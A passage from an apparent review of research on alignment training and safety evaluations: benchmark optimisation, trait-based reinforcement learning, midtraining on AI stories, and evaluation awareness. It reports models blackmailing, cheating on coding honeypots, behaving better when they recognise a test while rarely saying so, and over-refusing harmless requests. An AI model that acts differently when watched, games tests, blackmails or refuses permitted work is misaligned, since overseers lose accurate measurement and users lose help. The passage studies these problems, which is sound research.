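| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

For prompt injection, the middle-ranked method improved results by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the top-ranked method. For deception, the top-ranked method did no better than the middle-ranked one. The lowest-ranked deception method did worse than no training, even though its benchmark score had risen slightly.

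Chen and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Training on the benchmarks may stop helping once a model largely satisfies them. Small models with half an hour of training may already be near the safest behaviour they can reach. Or the returns may diminish steadily, without stopping at the middle. The second explanation fits prompt injection better than deception, because the prompt injection score of 2.1 is close to the best possible score of 1, while the deception score of 5.7 leaves plenty of room for improvement. Luck probably contributes too, because selection inflates the scores at the top more than those in the middle. With only four methods for each of two failures, there is too little data to settle the question.

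### Costs outside the score

The general-ability checks in the main experiment were too weak to detect moderate losses. Chen and colleagues report that instruction-following fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Every method still passed, because the check used 200 prompts and could only detect losses of more than about 11 to 13 points. The drops are stronger evidence together than individually, since if the changes were random and independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. They are not fully independent, because some methods share a starting model, but a real loss is more likely than chance.

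The researchers also had agents optimise the Petri audit itself, on ten kinds of misbehaviour at once. Over seven days with GLM-4-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, the best acceptable method scored 21.6 on a scale similar to headroom closed. Another method scored 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because the model refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 rejected methods, 69 had this problem. The main trade-off was between safety scores and helpfulness. Many methods also made at least one kind of misbehaviour slightly worse while reducing others, but significant increases were very rare.

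In a third experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. With only 2,400 training examples, the best version closed 65% of the gap on the audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Because the audit had become the training target, it could no longer show whether the improvement extended beyond the audit. The researchers also did not test whether any of their gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

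### Training on traits and on stories

Two OpenAI studies used training material that was less similar to the tests, and their results differed. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with difficult conversations. The conversations covered 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 domains, such as law and education. Each conversation had its own grading criteria, and the grade was the reward. They trained a comparison model on the usual data alone, with the same amount of computing power.

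The new model did better on 44 of 53 alignment, safety and health evaluations built by other teams, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the model was significantly worse on three. In the strictest test of transfer, the 5% consisted only of health conversations. That model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On impossible coding tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

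Jagadeesh and colleagues also kept the conversations but rewarded ordinary helpfulness instead of the traits. This produced no significant improvement on ten representative evaluations, while rewarding the traits significantly improved seven of them, so the conversations alone do not explain the gains. Some of the gains came from more frequent refusals, which rose from 13% to 24% on the evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. When the researchers compared only cases where neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

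OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested a different method, midtraining, which takes place after a model's initial training on general text and before it learns to act as an assistant. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 synthetic documents about AIs that choose the right action. They trained a second copy on documents about AIs that choose the wrong one, and gave a third no midtraining. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training.

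On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models ranked as expected, with the copy trained on good behaviour best and the copy trained on stories of misbehaviour worst. On most of the chat evaluations, these two scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third copy. On one chat benchmark, the copy trained on misbehaviour did better than the copy trained on good behaviour. On tests of agents, the average scores of all three did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that both sets of documents may have made alignment a more prominent topic for the model, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved.

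Anthropic had more success with documents. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on texts about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, which lowered its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, the benefit of constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Blackmail was also one of the few tests on which OpenAI's models trained on aligned documents did better than those trained on misaligned ones. Anthropic's later training rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding. Anthropic's documents also described the character the model was supposed to adopt. Neither study varied these factors separately.

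### Why some gains carry over

Using several varied tests probably helps. The one-benchmark runs are the most direct evidence, because they changed the number of scored tests but kept most of the procedure the same. The weak correlation between tests is another reason to expect a benefit. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, Jagadeesh and colleagues found an average rank correlation of only 0.11 between pairs of alignment evaluations. A model's rank on one test is therefore a poor predictor of its rank on another, and there is little reason to expect a search that optimises one test to improve results on the rest.

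The evidence for training on data unlike the test is more mixed. Training on advice dialogues or health conversations improved behaviour very different from that in the training data. But in OpenAI's midtraining study, documents about good behaviour mostly helped no more in chats than documents about misbehaviour, and neither kind made a significant difference on agent tasks overall. Unrevised advice dialogues did not help much either. Good results are easier to interpret when the training data is unlike the test, because a model that learns only from health conversations and then cheats less at coding cannot have memorised the coding test's format.

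The studies offer stronger evidence that it matters what training rewards or demonstrates. Adding ethical reasons to honeypot responses cut misbehaviour from 15% to 3%, and leaving out the final revision of the advice dialogues raised it from 1% to 19%. Replacing the trait reward with a helpfulness reward removed the gains from OpenAI's conversations. In each case, the situations stayed similar or identical while the target changed.

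Keeping an audit out of training lets developers see whether a gain is narrow, though it does not make the model safer. Without the separate audit, Kutasov and colleagues' honeypot-trained model, with a misbehaviour rate of about 1%, would have looked like a success.

### Models that recognise a test

All these scores, including those from separate audits, may depend on whether the model treats the situation as a test. Suppose it misbehaves at a rate of $r_T$ when it does and $r_U$ when it does not, and that it recognises a share $a$ of the test situations. The measured rate is then

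$$a\,r_T+(1-a)\,r_U$$

Training can lower the measured rate by reducing $r_U$, which is what developers want if the model does not suspect a test in ordinary use. It can also lower the rate by reducing only $r_T$, or by raising $a$ when $r_T$ is lower than $r_U$. With $r_T=7\%$ and $r_U=34\%$, raising $a$ from 0 to 80% would reduce the measured rate from 34% to 12.4% without changing how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test.

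*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the blogger peralice (2026), describes a small experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a coding honeypot. When the prompt began with a line identifying the task as a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

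A model can also look worse when it suspects a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six succeeded less often in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but describing what the evaluation measured did. Correct and false descriptions moved the success rate in opposite directions. A model may therefore score badly because it misunderstands what a test is for, and training could raise the score just by correcting that mistake.

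Developers can't solve the problem by discarding the transcripts in which a model mentions a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the policy think tank IAPS, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%. Discarding the 2.3% would leave most of the affected transcripts in place.

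Anthropic therefore also looks for signs of test awareness inside the model. For Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge linked these signs to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a blog post about these results, points out that Anthropic gives little indication of how large the effect on behaviour was, or whether it made the model look safer or less safe. Without that information, readers cannot correct the audit score.

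Researchers have tried to reduce models' awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Hua and colleagues, who changed a model's internal activations during a test, which made it behave more as it does in ordinary use. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model it was testing voiced suspicion so often.

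The training studies only partly address this problem. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose initial training predated the publication of the blackmail scenario, so the models could not have memorised it, but they could still have recognised it as artificial. The researchers suspect that Claude treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story. Chen and colleagues had agents optimise the audit directly and rejected methods that increased the model's awareness of being tested. This check keeps awareness from rising but does not remove the awareness the model started with. OpenAI did not control for awareness in its midtraining study.

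Jagadeesh and colleagues provide the most useful check, because 16 of their 53 evaluations drew on data from real use. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of the 16, so its improvement does not depend entirely on artificial prompts. But its average gain on those 16 was 3.6 points, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. The other 37 may have left more room for improvement, or some of the larger gain may come from prompts that look like tests.

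Data from real use is also limited, because it contains few of the rare, high-stakes situations that honeypots imitate. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed evaluations with monitoring during training and use, and with audits that search for failures. But monitoring may become less dependable. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening in the institute's tests of unreleased models.
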